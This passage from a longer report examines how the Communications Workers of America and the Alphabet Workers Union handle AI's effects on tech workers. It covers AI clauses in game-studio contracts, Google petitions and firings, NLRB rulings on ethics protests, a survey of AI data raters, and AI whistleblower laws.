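|---|---|---|---|
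| Notice | 60 days | 60 days, or pay instead | 30 days |
| Pay after five years' service | 10 weeks' severance | 14 weeks' severance | Six paid weeks to look for other work |
| Recall | List kept for one year, but the company chooses whom to recall | Right to open jobs for 14 months | No recall right |
| Use of contractors | May not directly cause layoffs | Must leave first if hired in the past year for similar work | Individual subcontractors only, for up to six months |

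ZeniMax and Blizzard both pay a week of severance for every six months worked, up to 39 weeks, but Blizzard workers get an additional four weeks. ZeniMax instead has a four-week minimum, which helps only people with less than two years' service.

Blizzard's recall rights are stronger than ZeniMax's mainly because laid-off workers have a right to return to any open job they are qualified for across Blizzard's bargaining units. ZeniMax has to look at its recall list before hiring but can reject everyone on it. Blizzard's recall rights also last slightly longer, at 14 months compared with one year, but they run from the layoff announcement, so someone who works through a 60-day notice period has about 12 months left.

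The restrictions on contractors do not stop a studio from replacing testers with software. ZeniMax cannot lay off testers as a direct result of giving their work to "internal or external workers", but an AI tool is not a worker. The union would have a better case if a software vendor's staff did part of the testing.

### An AI tool for game testing

A hypothetical studio with 40 testers wants to buy an AI tool to replay finished parts of a game every night and report anything that has broken. The testers spend about a quarter of their time on this work, and management expects to need ten fewer of them.

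Under the ZeniMax contract, the studio must tell the union about the tool, normally at least 14 days before introducing it, because it may affect the testers' work. The union can then ask to bargain over the effects. It might propose that the studio retrain the ten testers, pay them more severance, or eliminate the jobs only as people leave. It could also ask for limits on how many of the tool's reports each remaining tester has to check. The studio must discuss these proposals in good faith, but it doesn't have to discuss whether to buy the tool. If the talks reach a genuine deadlock, it can go ahead.

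The ten testers would then receive 60 days' notice, and the union could also bargain over the effects of the layoffs. The studio could offer voluntary departures first. Testers who volunteered would get two weeks' pay for every six months of service, so one with five years at the company would leave with 20 weeks' pay instead of 10. Temporary testers are worse off because the layoff article generally excludes them. The studio can end their jobs early for a legitimate business reason with 30 days' paid notice.

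If the studio skips all this and switches the tool on without telling anyone, the union has 30 days from learning of it to file a grievance. The complaint goes to a supervisor, then the department head, then the company's labor relations staff, and finally an arbitrator, with mediation as an option. If each stage took as long as the contract allows, the case could take more than a year to reach a hearing, and the grievance procedure has no step for switching the tool off in the meantime. The arbitrator could order the studio to bargain, and could probably order it to compensate the testers or suspend the tool until it has bargained. But the contract forbids the arbitrator to add to its terms, so the arbitrator could not permanently ban the tool only because it eliminates jobs.

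The union could also go to the NLRB. The board's usual remedy when an employer lays people off without bargaining over the effects is at least two weeks' back pay. That would be a small cost to a studio eliminating ten salaries.

Under the Blizzard contracts, the two sides might first dispute whether the effect is material. Losing ten of 40 jobs clearly would be, but a trial on one game might not. If the effect is material, the studio has to bargain over the impacts before using the tool. It must also keep the tool's work under appropriate human review, so it could not let the tool approve a build without a human check. Some testers would keep their jobs to do that checking, though the requirement does not set a number. The studio would have to dismiss recently hired contractors in similar jobs before laying off its own testers, and it would owe each tester it laid off four more weeks' pay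 than ZeniMax would.

The union can't block the tool in either case. At ZeniMax it also can't strike over the tool, because the contract bans strikes and slowdowns until the end of April 2028. The union can delay the tool and make the layoffs more expensive, which might persuade a studio to keep some testers if the expected savings are small. If the tool is cheap and replaces many people, severance and a few months' delay probably won't change the decision.

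For now, the clauses can be judged mainly on their wording, because ZeniMax's took effect only in June 2025 and the Blizzard and Activision contracts are newer.

### Googlers for Job Security

Google's own engineers have no contract, so AWU-CWA relies on public pressure. Its campaign, Googlers for Job Security, dates from January 2023, when Google laid off 12,000 people. On July 16, 2026, members took a petition signed by 4,500 employees to Google's Mountain View campus. KQED's *4,500 Google Employees Demand Job Security Amid Big Tech Layoffs* (2026) reports that the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, did not meet them, although union leaders described a productive conversation with a member of his staff.

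The petition asked for guaranteed severance and an established policy of voluntary exit packages. It also asked that workers be allowed to take severance as extended paid leave, which would help them keep their health insurance and, in some cases, their immigration status. Another demand was an end to Google's performance review system, which one speaker compared to grading on a curve.

Google had more than 190,000 employees in March 2026, so about 2.4 percent of them signed the petition. The signers outnumber AWU-CWA's members several times over, but they are far short of the 30 percent needed to request an election. ZeniMax's testers already have the guaranteed severance that the petition asks for.

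The union counts Google's voluntary exit offers as a win. In January 2025, Google made these offers to US employees in the division responsible for Android and Pixel phones, and it later extended similar offers to other divisions. AWU-CWA members had already been circulating a petition asking Google to offer buyouts before making any compulsory layoffs, so the timing fits the union's account.

But Google had other reasons to offer buyouts. It had merged its Android and hardware teams the year before, and companies often use buyouts to cut staff with less resentment and legal risk. The timing alone doesn't show whether the petition or these other reasons led to the offers. Evidence from a management statement or internal document that the petition influenced the decision would be much better. The campaign may well have made buyouts more attractive to Google by showing that employees preferred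 them, but Google still decides who receives an offer and when, so the 2026 petition asked for a permanent policy.

### Legislation on AI at work

Contracts protect only the workers they cover, so CWA also works with other unions on legislation. CWA wants government policy to give collective bargaining and consultation with workers a central role in the adoption of AI.

The wider labor movement also wants to limit automated management decisions. In 2025, California unions backed the No Robo Bosses Act, which would have stopped employers from relying solely on an automated system to discipline or fire someone. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that October. In May 2026, he signed an executive order on preparing for job losses from AI. KQED reports that its policy options included severance standards.

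Call-center workers are closer to CWA's traditional membership. The union supports the Keep Call Centers in America Act, which a Democratic and a Republican senator introduced in 2025. Companies would have to give the government 120 days' notice before moving call-center work overseas, and those that did so could lose access to federal grants and loans. Companies would also have to tell callers when they were dealing with AI and transfer them to a person in the United States on request. The bill would make it harder for a company to remove human agents altogether, though it would not ban automation.

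CWA has also opposed federal efforts to override state AI laws. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed ten-year moratorium on such laws from a budget bill. President Donald Trump revived the effort that December with an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. Workers without a union have the most to lose if state laws are overridden, because the AI clauses in CWA's contracts would remain in force.

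## Protest, refusal and whistleblowing over what tech companies build

US labor law protects workers who protest their own working conditions much better than those who protest their employer's products or customers. A union contract can make it harder to fire workers who object, and whistleblower laws protect some people who report dangers. CWA wants workers to have the right to refuse AI work they consider unethical, but it has not yet announced a contract that gives them that right.

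Suppose Fernway, a fictional maker of route-planning software, begins adapting its product for military drones. One engineer objects to the project and finds that the software sometimes ignores no-fly zones. If there is no union contract, Fernway can usually fire the engineer for any reason the law does not forbid. Labor law would protect the engineer for joining coworkers in a complaint about the project's long hours, but probably not for demanding that Fernway drop the customer. A whistleblower law might protect the engineer for reporting the no-fly zone fault to a regulator, if the fault broke a law.

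A typical union contract requires "just cause" for dismissal. Fernway would have to show an arbitrator a good reason for firing the engineer, and the arbitrator could give the engineer the job back. This protection applies whatever the engineer was protesting about, but arbitrators generally expect people to follow an order and file a grievance afterwards, unless the order is illegal or puts them in danger. Coworkers and the press can help at any stage, and a company may give way to avoid bad publicity, but it doesn't have to.

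### Protests about products and customers

The NLRA protects joint action for "mutual aid or protection". In *Eastex, Inc. v. NLRB* (1978), the Supreme Court read that phrase broadly enough to cover some political causes. It also said that a cause can be too remote from workers' interests as employees to be protected, so a protest's legal status depends largely on its purpose.

Amazon fired two technology workers after they publicly supported its warehouse staff. The NLRB's lawyers told a regional office to issue a complaint, and Amazon settled in September 2021, according to Bloomberg Law's *Amazon Fired Techies Who Aided Warehouse Workers, NLRB Memo Says* (2021). Warehouse conditions count as working conditions even when office staff protest them, but the law gives less protection to an engineer who objects to the company's choice of customer.

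#### Google's dismissals of 2019

In November 2019, Google fired four engineers: Laurence Berland, Paul Duke, Rebecca Rivers and Sophie Waldman. Duke, Rivers and Waldman had urged coworkers to oppose contracts with US Customs and Border Protection. Google said the four had broken its data security rules by searching for and sharing material they did not need for their jobs. Soon afterwards it fired Kathryn Spiers, who had written a browser pop-up reminding colleagues of their right to organize. Google said she had abused access to internal tools.

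CWA filed charges that December. *Google Illegally Fired and Spied on Workers Who Tried to Organize* reports that the NLRB issued a complaint a year later, over Berland and Spiers only. The workers' lawyer, Laurie Burgess, said the agency's Division of Advice had decided that the other three workers' protest against the border agency was not protected. Berland welcomed the complaint as proof that workers may speak about "issues of ethical business", but the complaint excluded the three workers whose cases would have tested that claim most directly.

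President Joe Biden then replaced the NLRB's general counsel, who decides which charges the agency prosecutes. Congress had not changed the statute, but in 2021 the acting general counsel concluded, according to Gizmodo's *Biden’s NLRB to Google*, that Google had "arguably violated" it by firing the other three as well.

The trial opened in August 2021. Google's lawyer argued that employees have no right to protest the company's choice of clients. Fortune (2021) reported that Berland settled separately that year. The others settled in March 2022, before the judge ruled. Vice's *Google Settles With 4 Engineers Over Complaint It Fired Them for Organizing* reports that the terms are secret and that none of the four fired workers in the deal got their jobs back. The settlement also kept private hundreds of documents about Project Vivian, an anti-union effort that a Google lawyer described as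 a way to convince employees "that unions suck."

Even a victory at trial might not have established a right to protest over ethics. Duke said the case depended on whether Google had enforced its data policy selectively against people engaged in protected activity. A judge could have ruled for the workers for that reason, especially since some of them had also tried to form a union.

The workers were unhappy with CWA, which stopped paying for their own lawyer in March 2021 because it said the NLRB's attorneys could handle the case. They also complained that the union had not supported the subpoenas that uncovered the Project Vivian documents. Tom Smith, CWA's organizing director, replied that the workers had chosen individual settlements, while the union was still litigating to establish protection for political and social justice advocacy. Relying on the NLRB's attorneys saves money, but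 it leaves the legal argument to an agency whose position can change under a new president.

#### Google's dismissals of April 2024

In April 2024, workers held sit-ins at Google offices in New York and Sunnyvale, California, to protest Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion contract under which Google and Amazon provide cloud services to the Israeli government. No Tech for Apartheid, an activist campaign that is not part of CWA, organized the protests. A complaint by the workers alleged that Google had unfairly fired or suspended about 50 people, Claims Journal reported. Google denied the workers' claim that the Israeli military was using its technology lethally in Gaza. The company said it had fired the protesters for illegally disrupting its business, according to The Washington Times (2024).

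The workers filed their complaint on April 29. The NLRB docket for a charge of that date, *Google, LLC* (2024), lists an allegation of retaliation for concerted activity, but no decision or settlement. The case was still open in May 2026. The workers would have to show that their protest was about working conditions, and then defend their use of a sit-in. The Supreme Court held in *NLRB v. Fansteel Metallurgical Corp.* (1939) that an employer could fire strikers who had seized its factory. A short, peaceful office protest is much milder, but Google can argue that it had a right to clear its premises.

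#### The Microsoft memo

The NLRB's lawyers took a clearer position in July 2026, in a case about Microsoft's cloud contracts with Israel. Two employees had invited coworkers to a walkout, vigil, speaker series and fundraiser on Microsoft's campus in 2024. Security staff repeatedly told them to move to nearby public property, but the two went ahead on the campus, and Microsoft fired them.

In the NLRB's *Microsoft Corporation, 19-CA-364190 (Advice closing email)* (2026), the Division of Advice concluded that the firings were lawful because the protest aimed to cut Microsoft's ties with Israel, raise awareness of conditions in Gaza and raise money for relief. The invitation linked to a toolkit, which linked to an older petition that included a demand about employees' safety and free speech, but the lawyers considered this connection too weak. They also rejected the argument that the contracts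 could damage Microsoft's reputation and eventually its employees' pay. They wrote that efforts to influence a company's product or general direction are unprotected, even if they affect its finances.

The memo does not bind the board, as Decker (2026) points out on the labor law site OnLabor. But a worker cannot take a charge to the board if the general counsel declines to prosecute it, so the memo will probably end similar cases before the board hears them.

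The board's own precedent is somewhat more protective. In a 2024 case, the board protected a Home Depot employee who wrote "BLM" on a work apron, because the message grew out of complaints about racial discrimination at the store. Under that decision, a protest can be protected if one of its objectives concerns working conditions, even when its other objectives matter more. A federal appeals court refused to enforce the decision in 2025, on other grounds. Labor Relations Update's *When Is a Protest in the Workplace Not a Workplace Protest* (2026) reports that General Counsel Crystal Carey wants the board to overturn the 2024 decision. A lawyer quoted in McCarter & English's *New NLRB Memo Shows Limited Labor Protections for Political Protest* notes that a future board could move the other way.

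Under current enforcement, CODE-CWA is mostly wrong to believe that protected activity covers "the ethical use of our labor", though it is right about complaints that concern both ethics and working conditions. For example, AI raters who protest that five-minute deadlines make them approve bad medical advice are also complaining about the pace of their work. But adding a token demand about pay to a protest over a military contract probably won't protect it. The Microsoft memo quotes a court's warning against "wrapping an unprotected goal in a protected one".

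Some tech workers cannot use this law. In February 2026, the NLRB dropped its case over engineers SpaceX had fired, leaving the company under a separate labor law for railroads and airlines. That law lacks equivalent protection for collective action, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Labor Board Gives Up Oversight of Musk’s SpaceX*.

### What AWU-CWA has done

AWU-CWA went public in January 2021, a month after the AI ethics researcher Timnit Gebru left Google. WRTV's *Black employees win workplace commitments from Google in racial discrimination settlement* reports that Gebru described being pushed out after a dispute over a paper on the dangers of a new kind of AI. Google said it had accepted her resignation. The dispute gave the new union a prominent example of what it opposed, but organizing had started earlier. Duke, Spiers and Waldman had taken part in efforts to form a union before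 Google fired them.

In February 2025, Google dropped its pledge not to use AI for weapons or surveillance. AWU-CWA's president, Parul Koul, criticized the company in Wired for doing so without consulting employees or the public, even though employees had long opposed military work. The union could not make Google bargain over the change.

More than 600 employees signed a letter in 2026 against a Pentagon AI deal. Workers can organize such a letter without a union, so the signatures are not evidence that the signers support AWU-CWA or that it led the effort. The British unions at Google DeepMind are separate from AWU-CWA. In November 2026, Google agreed to let another British union, Prospect, recruit in its UK offices after a new law gave unions a right to enter workplaces, as Stan (2026) reported in *Google opens its UK offices to union recruiters*. US law gives AWU-CWA no comparable right.

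### The antitrust speech case

AWU-CWA has had more success defending workers' right to talk about their jobs. In August 2024, a federal judge ruled against Google in the Justice Department's antitrust case over online search. Kent Walker, Google's president of global affairs, then emailed all employees, telling them to "refrain from commenting on this case, both internally and externally." AWU-CWA filed a charge with the NLRB that month.

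Google settled a National Labor Relations Board (NLRB) case on March 24, 2025, according to the NLRB's docket, *Google* (2024). The company sent US employees a notice rescinding its rule against discussing the Justice Department's antitrust case. CNBC's *Google reverses policy telling workers not to discuss DOJ antitrust case* (2025) called the change a major victory for staff. PYMNTS reports that workers may now discuss how the case could affect their jobs.

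The union had a strong argument because the case could change its members' working lives. The government was asking the court to consider making Google sell its Chrome browser or Android operating system. Under Walker's instruction, an Android engineer could not tell a coworker that their team might lose their jobs in a sale.

The settlement does not let that engineer publish Google's legal strategy. An expert quoted in *Google accused of violating labor law* (Feiner, 2024) said the company could have compelling interests in protecting it. In a March 2026 memo, the NLRB's lawyers also sided with an employer that had fired someone for posting a link to a confidential internal meeting. The post lost legal protection, even though the link was password-protected, because the meeting had covered sensitive business information (Barnes & Thornburg, *Loosening the Reins*). Someone who leaks the results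 of an AI safety test would face the same risk of losing protection.

AWU-CWA also asked the Justice Department to include worker protections in the antitrust remedy. The department's final proposal would have barred Google from retaliating against people who reported possible violations of the court's order. Google's proposal had no such provision, according to Alphabet Workers Union's *Union Victory Against Google’s Antitrust Gag Order* (2025).

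### Ghost Workers in the AI Machine

Many of the people who first see an AI system's mistakes work for Google's vendors. In February 2025, AWU-CWA accused a Hitachi-owned vendor of illegally stopping AI staff from discussing their pay and firing one who did (Eidelson, 2025, *Alphabet AI workers were illegally silenced about pay, complaint alleges*). That September, AWU-CWA, CWA and the advocacy group TechEquity published a wider study of US data workers, who label data and who test and correct AI systems.

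AWU-CWA and TechEquity's *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine* draws on a survey of 160 people, conducted between April and July 2025, and interviews with 15 of them. The respondents worked for 28 vendors, most often Telus, GlobalLogic, Scale AI and WeLocalize. Their median wage was $15 an hour for 29 paid hours a week, or $22,620 a year. A quarter relied on public assistance. Two-thirds spent at least three hours a week waiting at their computers for tasks, and only 30 percent received pay for waiting.

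The study argues that these conditions also make AI worse. About 69 percent of respondents had target times for their tasks, and more than half of those said the targets were often too short for accurate work. A GlobalLogic rater said managers had told staff to ask Google's Gemini about unfamiliar subjects instead of researching them, so Gemini was helping to grade Google's AI. Another worker saw a model recommend ginkgo for tardive dyskinesia, a movement disorder, and called the advice completely false.

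These accounts make the argument plausible, and rushed raters probably make more mistakes. But the researchers did not measure the quality of any AI system, and their survey cannot show how many of those mistakes reach the public despite a company's other checks.

The sample is also likely to overrepresent people with complaints. AWU-CWA tested the questionnaire on its members, and the researchers then recruited respondents through social media and worker networks. The introduction to TechEquity and AWU-CWA's *AI Raters/Data Workers Survey* said the results would support organizations "working to build worker power." Some findings rest on very few answers. The study reports that 73 percent believed they had at times earned less than the minimum wage, but only 22 people had worked out their effective pay.

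The study's headline claim that 87 percent of respondents regularly get tasks for which they lack training is misleading, because it includes people who said this happened "sometimes", meaning at least once a month. Only 46 percent said it happened several times a week or more. The survey is good evidence that these problems exist at several large vendors, but not of how common they are among the tens of thousands of people who do such work.

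It also shows how hard it can be for data workers to object to a project. One had labeled satellite images without knowing what they were for. Nondisclosure agreements discourage workers from speaking publicly, and the NLRA does not protect those who are independent contractors.

### A right to refuse

CWA wants its contracts to let workers "refuse work on AI systems they deem unethical". Neither the ZeniMax contract's article on AI nor the Accenture contract for Google Help staff contains such a right. CWA did not list one among the terms it announced for the Blizzard and Activision contracts.

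Without a contract clause protecting the right to refuse a task, refusing is risky even for a group. Workers can strike over their working conditions, but the NLRB does not protect people who stay at work and refuse only some of their tasks.

Employers could object to CWA's wording because, if each worker decides what is unethical, a team with scarce skills could stop a project by refusing together. A narrower clause might entitle objectors to transfer without losing pay when other suitable work is available. A union might win this more easily than a say over which customers the company serves, because unions ordinarily bargain over assignments and discipline.

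Many contracts negotiated by CWA's journalists' union, the NewsGuild, set a partial precedent by letting reporters keep their names off stories they object to, although they still have to write them. Most respondents in the Ghost Workers survey also said they could opt out of violent or otherwise disturbing material or move to another project, but 11 percent said their employer would fire them if they did not sign a consent form for such material. A contract would make the option to refuse enforceable, and could extend it from material that harms workers to systems they think will harm others.

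### Whistleblower laws

Whistleblower laws cover people who report wrongdoing, including those who act alone and have no complaint about their own jobs. Their main weakness in AI is that a dangerous system may be legal. In 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind complained in an open letter that ordinary whistleblower laws did not cover the risks they worried about. One of them, Daniel Kokotajlo, had risked nearly $2 million in OpenAI shares by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticize the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage, Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) write in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*. A less prominent worker might not have received the public support that helped Kokotajlo.

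The federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in 2025, would fill some of this gap. It would protect employees and independent contractors who report a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security, even if nobody had broken a law. In August 2026, Sayidali and colleagues were still urging Congress to strengthen its proposals.

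California already has a narrower law, which protects employees of leading AI developers who report certain catastrophic risks, but mainly those whose job is to assess or manage serious safety incidents. Late amendments reduced the number of people it covers, according to *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025). The law may not protect an engineer on another team who discovers a danger by chance, or a data worker employed by a vendor.

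It is unclear whether CWA or AWU-CWA supports the federal bill. CWA's AI principles do not mention whistleblower laws. AWU-CWA has pursued related goals, including the anti-retaliation provision in the Google antitrust case. In the Ghost Workers study, it also sought freedom for data workers to raise concerns publicly despite nondisclosure agreements.

### Organizing beyond labor law

JS Tan and Clarissa Redwine, two writers on tech labor, argued in 2026 that organizing must reach beyond labor law and shop-floor issues. CODE-CWA similarly tells workers that "struggle shapes the law, not the other way around." Past ethics protests support Tan and Redwine in one respect, since Google's workers would never have challenged the border agency contracts or Project Nimbus if they had raised only the issues that the NLRB reliably protects.

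The reply is that workers who protest without a contract are exposed to dismissal. Google and Microsoft fired people who had organized over the companies' customers, and the NLRB has not reinstated any of them. A just-cause clause would at least have let those workers ask an arbitrator whether dismissal was too severe. The arbitrator might still have upheld it for people who ignored repeated instructions to leave.

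Google's own AI engineers, however, are far from the majority support they would need to win a contract. For now, they can act collectively only through protest and publicity, and organizing around ordinary complaints about pay or layoffs may be the safest way to recruit enough coworkers for a contract later.
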